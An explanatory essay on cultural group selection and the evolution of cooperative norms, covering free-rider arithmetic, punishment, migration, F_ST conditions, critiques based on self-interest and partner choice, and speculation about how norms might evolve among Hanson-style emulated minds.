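# Cultural group selection and cooperative norms, in human history and among emulated minds

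## What cultural group selection is, and what an economy of emulated minds would be

People cooperate with strangers on a scale that no other animal reaches. They pay taxes for roads they will never drive on and buy food from companies whose staff they will never meet. Ants and bees also work together in large numbers, but mostly among sisters. One explanation for human cooperation is cultural group selection, the theory that norms of fairness, trust and cooperation spread because groups that held them outcompeted groups that did not, by growing faster, winning more wars, drawing more imitators or attracting more newcomers.

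Since the 1990s a few economists and futurists have also written about a hypothetical society of software copies of human brains. These minds would start out with human habits and norms, and the firms and families they formed would probably compete hard. Would rivalry between those groups favour cooperative norms, as the theory claims it did among human groups? Or did the process depend on features of human life that copying would eliminate, such as the years a child spends learning how to behave?

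### The free-rider problem

Ten households share an unpaved lane that needs new gravel each spring. Suppose a day of work on the lane does three days' worth of good, spread evenly over the ten households, so that each gains 0.3. A household that works for a day gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 from its own effort, a net loss of 0.7. If all ten work, each ends up 2 ahead. But if one household stays indoors while the other nine work, it ends up 2.7 ahead and the nine get only 1.7. A household does better by staying indoors whatever the others do, and if everybody reasons that way, the lane gets no gravel. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it arises wherever it is hard to exclude people from a benefit that others provide, such as national defence or a clean office kitchen.

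Take two such lanes. In the first, eight households work and two don't, and the workers end up 1.4 ahead and the shirkers 2.4. In the second, only two work, and they end up 0.4 behind while the eight shirkers end up 0.6 ahead. Shirkers do better than workers in both lanes. Yet across the two lanes the average worker is 1.04 ahead and the average shirker only 0.96, because most of the workers live among other workers. A trait can therefore be bad for its bearer, compared with the neighbours, and still good for the group. If people everywhere imitate whoever does well, working can gain ground overall while losing ground in each lane.

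The result depends on the lopsided split. With five workers in each lane, the workers end up 0.5 ahead and the shirkers 1.5 ahead, so the workers lose their advantage. Even if the split starts out lopsided, shirking will tend to spread within each lane until the lanes look alike. So anyone arguing for group selection has to show that groups stay different enough to outweigh what cooperators lose within their own groups, a condition that biologists can write as an exact inequality.

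### How norms change the sum

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group learn from one another and enforce. Littering is the standard example in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2024): most communities expect people to dispose of their rubbish properly, and someone who drops it may be told off. People follow a norm because others' reactions make it in their interest to, or because they have come to hold the rule as their own. On the lane, shirking leaves a household 0.7 better off. If the neighbours' coldness leaves it worse off by more than that, working becomes the selfish choice.

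A cooperative norm requires people to give something up for the benefit of others or of the group. Typical examples are fairness, honesty and promise-keeping. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* collects some evidence on fairness. Children object to getting less than others, as do some monkeys and apes. Children also object to getting more, and it is unclear whether any other primate does. Many norms are not cooperative. Rules about gender roles, for example, can harm the society that keeps them. Punishment can sustain a harmful norm about as well as a useful one, which is one reason neighbouring groups can end up with quite different norms.

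People learn both norms and ways of enforcing them by imitation and teaching. Some societies expect a bystander to rebuke a queue-jumper, while others expect the bystander not to interfere. Psychologists call such rules about enforcement metanorms. The experiments in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) support the idea that people learn metanorms partly by watching others punish.

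Enforcing norms has its own free-rider problem. Rebuking a neighbour is unpleasant and sometimes risky, so each household would rather leave it to another. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) describes how people who cooperate but never punish can then outdo those who do both. In laboratory games, many people punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off, but *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about whether the same holds outside the laboratory and outside rich Western societies.

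Paying people to punish those who don't cooperate may reduce cooperation. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), people cooperated less when an outside punisher earned money by punishing, even before anyone had been punished. Participants who stood to gain from cooperation still tended to choose games with a paid punisher, which cut their expected earnings by nearly 20 percent. These were short games between strangers, so they don't show how a permanent police force would affect cooperation. They do suggest that punishment works partly by signaling disapproval, and that paying the punisher makes that signal less clear.

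### Darwin's tribes, and the difference between genes and culture

The idea predates the modern theory. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin (1871) wrote that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others of his tribe but gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". He also saw the free-rider problem. Because the bravest men die in greater numbers and leave fewer children, he thought natural selection within a tribe could scarcely increase their number. Part of his solution was praise and blame, which can move a man to acts that his own interest would not. Darwin added that such a man might do his tribe more good by his example than by having children who inherited his character.

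That last remark describes cultural transmission, but Darwin did not clearly separate culture from biological inheritance, and on the same pages he supposed that habits kept up for many generations probably become hereditary. The distinction matters here because group selection needs differences between groups. Children get their genes only from their two parents, and when people marry across a group boundary, the genes on either side mix and the groups become more alike. Many biologists therefore doubt that selection between groups did much to shape human genes for altruism.

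Norms spread differently from genes. A woman who marries into the next valley keeps her genes for life, but she may adopt the valley's customs within a few years, and sooner if her new neighbours punish lapses. Groups can therefore keep different norms even while people move between them. Norms also change faster than genes, and a group can lose a cultural contest without anybody dying, because its members adopt a more successful group's institutions or leave to join it. Cultural group selection includes both of these processes, as well as one group destroying or displacing another. It contrasts with within-group selection, where a trait spreads because its bearers do better than other members of the same group, as the shirkers do on each lane.

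### What an emulation is

An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how researchers might make one. They would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each small unit, such as a cell or synapse, and run a model of the brain on a computer. He compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works. Similarly, someone might emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence. Hanson called the result an upload, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he shortened "emulation" to "em".

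*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a chatbot that imitates someone, using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may match the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. A true emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none, because it reproduces the internal causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour.

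Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete synapse-level wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly, and work on mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest human sample mapped in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

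News about brain emulation since then has been about flies. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, though it had not released that part of the work, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In September, hobbyists used a new wiring diagram of a male fly to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out the exact strength of each one and much else. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body, trained a network to link the two, and got realistic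 walking, even though the combination makes no biological sense.

Forecasts vary. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press and written by a co-author of the 2025 report, describes a human emulation as likely within the next few decades, but acknowledges that no existing model has all the parts it would need. The discussion of emulated minds that follows is therefore based on theory.

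### Copying, wages, clans and firms

A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and more to train, but in Hanson's account, copying an emulation with the same skills would take only as long as loading a file onto new hardware. Copying a running mind is called forking. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying and diverge as their experiences differ. Copying matters for norms because a copy starts with the original's manners and scruples, whereas a child learns how to behave from parents, playmates and teachers, who may disagree, and may rebel against all of them.

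Hanson illustrates his argument about wages with a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. If she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, she will agree as long as the copy's life would be worth living. In an illustrative case, with numbers that are not Hanson's, contract lawyers earn 400 dollars a day, the hardware costs 10, and she would find life worth living on 15. A copy could also borrow to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. So she keeps agreeing, and each new copy lowers the wage a little, until it nears 15. By then many lawyers who wanted more have lost their work, although there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of her. The argument requires only a few people with her attitude,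 because they are the ones who get copied.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers a point at which emulations of about a thousand people compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to them. He expects almost all wages to fall by then to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and its utilities. He calls these wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until people have barely enough to live on. Such wages need not mean misery, since an em earning them could live in a pleasant virtual house and never feel hunger.

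Hanson's prediction depends on several conditions, most of which he states himself. He assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and he accepts that strong worldwide control of copying could stop the fall in wages, though it would require heavy surveillance. Identical copies would also be less able to take over work that needs a variety of minds. He further assumes that emulations arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability. That assumption looks much less safe in 2026 than it did in 2016, and if other software takes the jobs first, there may be no high wages left for copies to drive down. It would still be worth asking how copied minds would acquire their norms, but there would no longer be the same reason to expect an enormous population or the pressure on it.

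The two kinds of group that matter most in such an economy are copy-clans and emulation firms. A copy-clan is all the emulations copied, directly or through other copies, from one scanned person. Hanson expects clan members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do now, and to borrow, bargain and bear legal liability together. Some theorists go further and expect superorganisms, groups of related copies in which each is ready to be deleted if that serves the group's shared aims. An emulation firm is a business whose workers are emulations, usually from many clans. Most of the work in Hanson's firms is done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close, and whole teams that work well together may be copied as a unit. A clan has members in many firms and a firm has members of many clans, so it is far from obvious which of them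 would correspond to Darwin's tribe.

### Where the disagreements lie

Both sides of the debate over human history accept that people help their relatives, return favours and guard their reputations, but they disagree about whether this is enough to explain human cooperation. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as groups grow, so defenders of cultural group selection point to warfare and large irrigation systems, which they think individual advantage explains badly. Critics answer that a norm can spread because it benefits the people who follow it, or because people bargain their way to it. On this view, a group with good norms may well beat its rivals, but its norms did not arise from that competition.

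A second dispute is about what competition between groups rewards. Darwin's victorious tribe is faithful to its own members and conquers its neighbours, and his list of winning virtues includes obedience, because "any form of government is better than none". This combination of self-sacrifice for one's own group and hostility toward outsiders is called parochial altruism. A group can also win by taxing, conscripting or enslaving people without their consent. If that is mostly how groups have won, history gives little reason to expect competition to make people kinder, emulated or not.

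Hanson argued in 1994 that quick, cheap copying of emulated minds would make the evolution of values a strong force again, after centuries in which economic change has been faster. He did not settle whether selection would act mainly on groups or on the individual minds that copy themselves most. An employer could find one honest, hard-working person, run a million copies, and might then get them to cooperate with almost no effort. The employer could also delete any worker who objected and replace her for the price of the hardware, and so would need her goodwill much less.

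## The case that rivalry between groups spread cooperative norms

Darwin did not explain what stops tribes from growing alike when they trade, intermarry and take in one another's refugees. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson have worked on an answer for several decades. Their answer in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) rests on three assumptions: social pressure can hold a huge range of norms in place, people adopt the norms around them faster than migration mixes groups together, and competition between groups spreads the norms that help a group compete.

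### Punishment and conformity can stabilize almost any norm

On the lane of ten households, a household that stays indoors is 0.7 better off than if it worked. Suppose that everyone who works also snubs everyone who doesn't, that each snub leaves the shirker 0.1 worse off, and that the snubbers lose nothing. If the other nine households all work, a shirker loses 0.9 to snubs and would be better off working. If only five of them work, the shirker loses 0.5 and is still better off staying indoors. If seven work, the two choices are equal. So if nearly everyone works, they will go on working, and if hardly anyone does, the lane will keep getting muddier. Economists call each of these states a stable equilibrium, because no household gains by being the only one to change.

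The same snubs would sustain a useless rule just as well. Suppose the neighbours expected every household to wear a heavy ceremonial hat, at a cost of 0.7 and with no benefit to anyone. Once every household wore the hat, they would all keep wearing it. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, provided that it harms the punisher little and the offender a lot. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, add that theorists built many of these models to explain cooperation and only then found that the same pressures could sustain any equally costly act, whether or not it helped anyone. Their examples include food taboos, the binding of girls' feet, and the eating of dead relatives, which spread a fatal brain disease.

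Conformity can also keep a norm in place without enforcers. Conformist learning means copying the majority more often than its numbers alone would predict. If three of the four people a child watches do something one way, the child is more than 75 percent likely to do it that way too. A strong conformist bias can keep a behaviour common even if it leaves people worse off than the alternative. A weak bias may be enough to keep people punishing. Where almost everyone already cooperates, enforcers have hardly anyone to punish, so they are only slightly worse off than people who never punish, and a slight pull toward the majority outweighs that disadvantage.

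Since many norms can be stable, which one a group ends up with depends largely on accident and history. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that peoples in the same environment often cooperate on quite different things. One group may cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while another, just downstream, cooperates only in building houses and holding communal rituals. That pattern is hard to explain if norms simply reflect what the local environment rewards.

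### Why migration does not erase the differences

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) list seven reasons why migration often fails to make groups culturally alike. Several explain why newcomers adopt local customs. People learn quickly and accurately enough to take up those customs in full, and conformist learning draws them toward whatever most people around them do. Newcomers also need to coordinate with the locals, since nobody gains by driving on the left where everyone else drives on the right, and groups punish those who persist in their old customs.

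Two other things keep locals from copying the newcomer. People judge whom to imitate partly by accents and other marks of membership, and complex institutions are hard to borrow because even insiders only partly understand how they work. The seventh mechanism, copying prestigious people, creates differences between groups more than it protects them, because one admired person's habits can become a whole village's custom.

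Boyd and colleagues used a simulation to show that fast learning preserves differences between groups. They divided a population into 500 groups of 100 and gave it two norms, each of which left people better off than the other wherever it was common. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other. In every round, each person looked at someone else, who came from another group 2 percent of the time, and tended to copy that person if they were doing better. When this tendency was weak, the groups became more alike until only about a fifth of the variation was between them. When it was strong, the figure stayed near four fifths, even with larger groups.

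Boyd and colleagues wrote the paper to answer models by the biologist Laurent Lehmann and his co-authors in which cultural transmission made altruism harder to evolve. They don't dispute the mathematics. The models assume either that people adopt more successful behaviour slowly compared with the rate of mixing, or that the whole population mixes in every generation, so local pressure can't keep groups different. Groups can still differ in some of these models, but mainly because their members happen to have copied the same few people, which becomes less likely as a group grows.

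Boyd and colleagues offer evidence on which assumption fits real people. About four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs, and it is hard to believe that they all copied a handful of individuals. In a Fijian village of 210 people, researchers asked residents whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Some villagers were more popular choices than others, but the estimated chance that two people had learned from the same person was only about 3 to 5 percent. The boundary between Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although huge numbers of people have crossed it. The language example is weaker evidence that cooperative norms persist in the same way, because people often gain by cheating their neighbours, whereas nobody gains by speaking a language their neighbours can't follow.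 But the same boundary also separates populations with measurably different economic behaviour, which strengthens the case.

### How a norm gets from one group to another

Strong local pressure protects a good norm in the group that has it, but also protects worse norms in other groups. Boyd and colleagues considered a beneficial norm that is common in just one group, in a population where people can copy anyone in any group. The norm stays common in that group but does not spread, because outsiders who try it do worse than their neighbours and it dies out among them. So large differences between groups are not enough to spread a good norm, and something also has to push other groups past their tipping points or replace them.

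Richerson and colleagues describe three processes by which rivalry between groups can spread cooperative norms. In the slowest, groups with better norms grow faster, found more daughter groups, survive hard times or win wars, and eventually replace the others. Boyd and colleagues simulated a version of it with 50 groups of 1,000 people, only one of which began with the beneficial norm. They gave a group with no cooperators a 1.5 percent chance of dying out each year, roughly in line with estimates for tribal societies, and a fully cooperative group no chance. People from a single surviving group resettled each empty territory. The norm spread over 500 simulated years, even though learning within each group worked against it wherever it was rare.

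Groups can also imitate a successful neighbour. This works best if people see only a few nearby groups, because the successful one is then a large share of what they see. Enough of them may copy its norm that the rest of their group adopts it too. Their group then becomes an example to the next, and the norm can spread across a region. Imitation is likely to be quicker if the first people to copy are influential in their own group.

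The third process is migration. People leave groups that function badly for groups that function well, and if they adopt their hosts' norms, the better norms gain followers. The group they leave shrinks and weakens, and it may lose its next contest or its leaders may decide to copy other groups' norms.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, give an example in which any of these could operate. One population's norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm. Another's forbids stealing only from relatives, so its members lose animals to one another. The second population will tend to shrink relative to the first, because it grows more slowly, people leave, or people adopt the first population's norm. No member of the second population can fix the problem alone. Someone who stops taking strangers'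 livestock still loses livestock to strangers and also breaks the local norm. That person would have to move, or wait for most of the others to change at the same time.

If successful groups routinely absorb failed ones and teach them new ways, cultural selection between groups can be powerful "precisely when genetic selection at the group level is weakest", according to the research on group differences discussed below (quoted in MindBlog, 2009). Genetic selection is weak in this case because the mixing makes neighbouring groups genetically alike.

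### How different groups have to be

For a norm that always leaves its followers worse off than their neighbours, with no snubs to even things out, there is an exact answer. It depends on F_ST, the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than inside them. If every group has the same mix of cooperators and shirkers, F_ST is 0. If every group is uniform and the groups differ, it is 1. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale*, start from the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping that splits any change in a trait's frequency into one part from differences between groups and another from differences inside them. The costly trait spreads if

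gain to the group ÷ cost to the individual > (1 − F_ST) ÷ F_ST

The gain is how much a group's average fitness rises as its share of cooperators goes from 0 to 1. The cost is how much worse a cooperator does than a non-cooperator in the same group.

In a simple example, one group of 100 people has 80 cooperators and another has 20. Each person's fitness, meaning the number of successors they leave (children or imitators), is 1 plus 0.5 times the cooperators' share of their group, minus 0.1 if they cooperate. In the first group, cooperators have a fitness of 1.3 and the others 1.4, so the 80 cooperators become 104, the other 20 become 28, and the cooperators' share falls from 0.800 to 0.788. In the second group, the fitnesses are 1.0 and 1.1, and the share falls from 0.200 to 0.185. But the first group grows to 132 people and the second only to 108, so the overall share rises from 0.500 to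 0.517, or 124 of 240 people. If the groups start with 55 and 45 cooperators instead, they grow at nearly the same rate, and the overall share falls to 0.480.

F_ST accounts for the difference. With 80 and 20 cooperators, each group's share is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5. The variance between groups is therefore 0.3² = 0.09, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With 55 and 45 cooperators, F_ST is 0.01. The gain to the group is 0.4, which is the benefit of 0.5 minus the cooperators' own cost of 0.1, and the cost to the individual is 0.1, so the ratio of gain to cost is 4. The right-hand side of the condition equals 4 when F_ST is 0.2, so the 80/20 split meets the condition and the 55/45 split does not. The two lopsided lanes described earlier narrowly pass a similar test, with an F_ST of 0.36 against a break-even value of one third.

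If the same two groups continue under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators rises to about 0.59 after eight rounds and then starts to fall, because the first group comes to make up most of the population and shirkers keep gaining inside it. For cooperation to last, something has to renew the differences between groups, for example by splitting the larger one into new groups with unequal shares of cooperators.

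Bell and colleagues estimated F_ST for neighbouring countries, since neighbours are the groups most likely to compete. They calculated cultural F_ST from the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes and beliefs in many countries, and compared it with published genetic values. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, worked out what the condition requires at the median of each. The table shows his figures alongside others from the same literature, with the remaining F_ST values or ratios calculated from the formula.

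| Groups compared | F_ST | Gain must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, genes (median, Khan) | 0.003 | 311.5 |
| Neighbouring countries, culture (median, Khan) | 0.066 | 14.15 |
| Clans and territorial sections in northern Kenya, culture (Handley and Mathew) | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Ethnic groups in northern Kenya, culture (Handley and Mathew) | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |

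Culture gives selection between groups about twenty times more room than genes do. Even so, the room is small. With an F_ST of 0.066, a day's work on the lane would have to do more than 15 days' worth of good before willingness to work could spread as pure self-sacrifice, and the original example assumed three. The Kenyan ethnic groups come closer, and Bell and colleagues regard their own cultural figures as underestimates. Still, surveys of modern nations may be a poor guide to ancient tribes, because states have schools, laws and broadcasters that make their citizens alike. (Clans of near-identical emulations would presumably have an F_ST close to 1.)

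The genetic figure is also open to question. The economist Samuel Bowles, who thinks that group selection also acted on genes, has used a value of 0.076 for ancestral foragers. At that value the required ratio would be only about 12, so group selection could have acted on genes as easily as on culture. Bell and colleagues accept that small ancient populations would have differed more than modern nations do, but doubt that data from living peoples support a value so high. Handley and Mathew cite a later study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

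### Why selection between equilibria is easier

The usual objection to group selection is that groups would have to die out and replace one another implausibly fast to make up for what altruists lose inside them. This is a good objection to the kind of trait in the worked example, but the main claim of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich is about norms that have a tipping point. On the lane where workers snub shirkers, a household surrounded by workers loses nothing by working, so the cost in the formula is zero and any gain to the group, however small, is enough for group selection to favor working.

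This process, called equilibrium selection, is competition between groups that have settled on different stable norms. Selection within each group preserves these differences instead of opposing selection between groups, so the competition can have an effect even if it takes centuries.

The difficulty is then explaining how a norm that benefits its followers only when it is common becomes common in the first place. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways. In a small group, chance alone may be enough. People also copy several habits together. In Boyd and colleagues' imagined example, low-status men in a lakeside village who could not become hunters or warriors have formed a small fishing cooperative. The weather changes, fish become the main source of protein, and other villagers start to imitate the fishermen. They may pick up the fishermen's cooperativeness along with their fishing, until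 cooperation is common in the village. A shared shock can have the same effect, as when defeat in the Second World War seems to have moved Japan from a militaristic morality to a more pacifist one.

Even snubbing someone puts the punisher at some disadvantage. Boyd and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which punishers always did worse than people who cooperated without punishing. There were 128 groups of 128 people, and cooperation and punishment started out common in only one group. With strong learning, about 90 percent of people ended up cooperating and about 40 percent punishing. With weak learning, about 30 percent cooperated and almost nobody punished. The difference can't be put down to learning alone, because the run with strong learning also had ten times as much conflict between groups and ten times as much random change in behaviour. But the simulation does show how punishment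 can persist even though punishers do worse than other cooperators in their group. Groups with more punishers have more cooperators, which makes them less likely to disappear.

A high F_ST also has different implications when cooperation has a tipping point. Beheim and Bell (2024) find that it can either help or hinder the spread of traits that benefit the group, depending on how others' choices affect each person's payoff. The simple condition assumes that a cooperator's cost and contribution are the same whatever everyone else does, which isn't true of many social situations. If a village does best with some farmers and some smiths, for example, sorting all the farmers into one village and all the smiths into another makes both worse off.

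### What the winning norms are like

Competition between groups does not necessarily favour norms that people would want to live under. In Handley and Mathew's example, the successful norm protects the livestock only of people who follow it. Among the Turkana, one of the peoples they studied, men beat and fine warriors of their own age who show cowardice during a cattle raid. These punishments enforce cooperation in taking other people's cattle.

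The three processes probably differ in this respect. People generally move to places where they expect to live better, so migration should favour norms that are good for members, or at least for members who are free to leave and whom other groups will accept. War should favour norms that help a group win. Beheim and Bell suggest that the kind of contact between groups also matters. Where culturally distant neighbours can trade or help each other through a bad year, selection could favour generosity to outsiders instead of hostility.

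Bad norms can also survive because every competing group has them. Equilibrium selection can only pick from the norms that groups already have, so if every group in a region binds its daughters' feet, competition cannot select against the custom until a group without it appears. Even then, a group that has both a harmful custom and an excellent army may spread the two together.

### Tribal social instincts

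Richerson and Boyd propose the tribal social instincts hypothesis to explain the emotions that make people care about norms. They argue that once groups could teach and enforce even simple norms, people who were bad at following them left fewer descendants, because they were punished, had poorer chances of finding a mate and were neglected in childhood. More docile people found it easier to join large, rule-bound groups and learn their technology. Culture changes faster than genes, so genes adapted to norms that already existed, perhaps over several hundred thousand years. On this account, competition between tribes of a few hundred to a few thousand people left their descendants with innate sympathy and loyalty. Chudek and Henrich describe a related outcome, an evolved "norm-psychology" that culturally transmitted norms helped to shape.

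The hypothesis depends on ancient people having cooperated well beyond the family. Boyd and Richerson's *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* collects evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers did so, for example by hunting communally and building shared facilities. They conclude that a psychology shaped only in small groups is unlikely to explain the large-scale cooperation of farming societies. Marginal Revolution's *Did humans evolve to be suited for large-scale cooperation as well?* (2021) commented that, if this is true, a fair amount of social science would need revising, including the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the longing for solidarity is a relic of life in small bands. The weak point is inferring how foragers lived tens of thousands of years ago from those whom outsiders could observe.

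There is good evidence that culture can change genes. Dairying favoured adults who could digest milk, and the denser populations that came with farming favoured blood variants that protect against malaria. For genes that affect social behaviour, Richerson and colleagues conceded in 2016 that no such evidence yet existed. They suggest testing the hypothesis that norms changed these genes by dating the spread of genes for docility. If those genes spread early in human evolution, before any sign of sophisticated culture, norms are unlikely to have driven the change. A date within the last 150,000 years would fit the hypothesis much better. Even if the hypothesis failed, equilibrium selection could still have spread cooperative norms, since it requires people who learn from their neighbours and punish offenders, however they came to be that way.

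## The case that cooperative norms arose without selection between groups

Competition between groups can spread a good norm only after some group has adopted it. Boyd and colleagues explain that first step by chance, imitation or a shared shock, and attribute most of the norm's later success to competition. Their critics think the first step explains nearly all cooperative norms. If people can see which rules would benefit them and can make their neighbours keep to those rules, cooperative norms could arise in each group separately, without any group having to outcompete another.

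### Rules that benefit the people who enforce them

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, call their version of this idea self-interested enforcement. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, want others to behave in ways that benefit them, and use whatever means they have to get them to do so, including punishment, reward, gossip and lies. They also assume that some people are much better placed to do this than others. A group's rules should then reflect who can enforce what.

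This differs from the models in which snubs could keep a whole village wearing useless hats. In those models, people punish because others do or to avoid being punished themselves, and punishing is equally burdensome for everyone. If people instead choose what to punish based on their own interests, hardly anyone will bother to enforce hat-wearing.

Where power is unequal, we would expect the rules to be unequal too. A study of Malagasy households recorded 39 rules about authority, most of them about how a man's wife and children had to treat him. For example, they could not eat before he did, or bring a case against him even if he was in the wrong. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, villagers who had a chief owed him a hind limb from every four-footed animal they killed, while villages whose members considered themselves equals paid their headmen no tribute. The law allowed captains of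 merchant ships to use force, and the rules on those ships were autocratic. Pirates owned their ships jointly, no such law backed any one man, and they ran their ships more democratically.

On this account, rules that help the whole group arise when the enforcers' interests overlap with everyone else's. After settling a quarrel over a horse that one man had borrowed without asking, Cheyenne chiefs announced that anyone who did this and tried to keep the horse would be whipped. Chiefs and horse owners both benefit from a quiet camp. Where power is more equal, people can agree on rules together. Miners in the California Gold Rush voted on rules to protect claims and safety when there was no working legal system. Fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, spent ten years perfecting a system of rotating fishing spots. Glowacki similarly argues in *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions* that East African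 herding peoples built institutions to solve local problems, such as settling conflicts and finding mates.

This reasoning may extend to large societies. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) propose that large societies emerged from small ones because people could negotiate rules under which cooperation benefited each individual, even in a big group. *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (2021) makes a similar case and adds that people act largely out of self-interest when dealing with non-relatives.

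### How a duty to share could arise and disappear

In a hypothetical example, ten households hunt large game. Each day, each household has a one in five chance of making a kill, which provides ten meals but spoils by the next day. A household that eats only its own kills has meat one day in five. If all ten share, everyone has meat whenever at least one hunter succeeds, which happens on about 89 percent of days (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A successful hunter might prefer to keep the best cuts or give the surplus only to friends. But if his neighbours then stop sharing their kills with him, he goes from eating meat about nine days in ten to one day in five. Each household therefore has a selfish reason to share and to cut off anyone who doesn't.

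Then the households learn to smoke meat. A kill now lasts one household ten days and a hunter makes one every five days on average, so each household can feed itself. Neighbours can still threaten to stop sharing with a hunter, but he no longer has much reason to care. Singh and colleagues expect a duty to share to weaken in these conditions, without any competition between groups. Anthropologists have long observed that when people start storing food, private ownership of energy-rich foods tends to replace communal rights.

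The Tsimane of Bolivia look like an exception, because households more involved in markets do not have weaker sharing norms. Singh and colleagues explain that markets there do not protect families from ordinary risks and sometimes expose them to new ones, so people need one another as much as before. That may be right, but the hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers measured how much people need one another before looking at how much they share.

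A duty to join a cattle raid is harder to explain this way. Each warrior is safer if the others don't run, so his age-mates have a selfish reason to want cowards punished, as they are among the Turkana. But each would rather someone else did the punishing. Singh and colleagues suggest that people who join in collective punishment show that they will be reliable partners in future, which may make punishing worthwhile. This is plausible among men who will raid together for years, but less so among conscripts who will never see one another again.

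### What defenders of group selection say about self-interest

Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham published an earlier version of this argument as a commentary on an article by Richerson and colleagues. In their reply, Richerson and colleagues ask why the Cheyenne chiefs stopped at a whipping. A selfish chief, they argue, would do better to keep the stolen horse, take the thief's wife, or punish only people he disliked. They accept that leaders sometimes make good rules, because interests happen to align or a leader misjudges his own advantage. But they think selection between groups keeps the good rules and weeds out the selfish ones.

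The point about the horse is not very strong, because a chief who depends on his followers' support can't take their horses and wives for long. Richerson and colleagues say as much when they note that self-serving leaders risk resistance and revolt. Their comparison with other animals is better. Many social animals have powerful individuals who coerce the rest, yet none has property rights or rules for providing public goods, and their cooperation is mostly among kin. So power and self-interest can't be enough to produce such rules. Singh and colleagues would agree, since they think people also need language, an ability to recognise shared goals, and a habit of choosing partners who contribute to those goals. The disagreement is about where these traits came from. Richerson and colleagues think that the emotions behind them, at least, evolved among people whose norms competition between groups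 had already shaped.

Self-interest can also create institutions that competition between groups then spreads. In the ancient Chinese state of Qin, the statesman Shang Yang introduced reforms that curbed the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthened the rising landlord class he advised. The reforms also let the state mobilise far more of its resources, and Qin went on to dominate its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire.

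Self-interest can also stop a good institution from spreading. Singh and colleagues cite the argument that Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph I of Austria blocked factories and railways because they feared that peasants gathered in cities would organise against them. If group selection by imitation fully explained how institutions spread, these rulers would have copied their more successful neighbours. On the self-interest account, a group copies a better rule only if the people who would have to enforce it expect to benefit.

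### Fairness and the choice of partners

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that fairness evolved because people competed to be chosen as partners, a process that needs no chief or meeting. Suppose that two people in a boat catch ten fish, which they could not do alone, and that either could easily find another partner who splits the catch evenly. Someone who offers a partner only three fish will soon have no partner. Someone who regularly gives away seven will find partners easily but keep fewer fish than someone who splits the catch evenly. People who share evenly therefore do best.

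Baumard and colleagues think that natural selection turned this pressure into a real sense of fairness, because the most reliable way to look fair is to be fair. A person who calculates each time whether to cheat is likely to misjudge eventually, and others will hear about it. Roberts (2013) responded in *Competitive morality* that mutual benefit is only part of the explanation. He thinks people also work to make themselves attractive as partners, which could lead them to be more generous than fairness requires.

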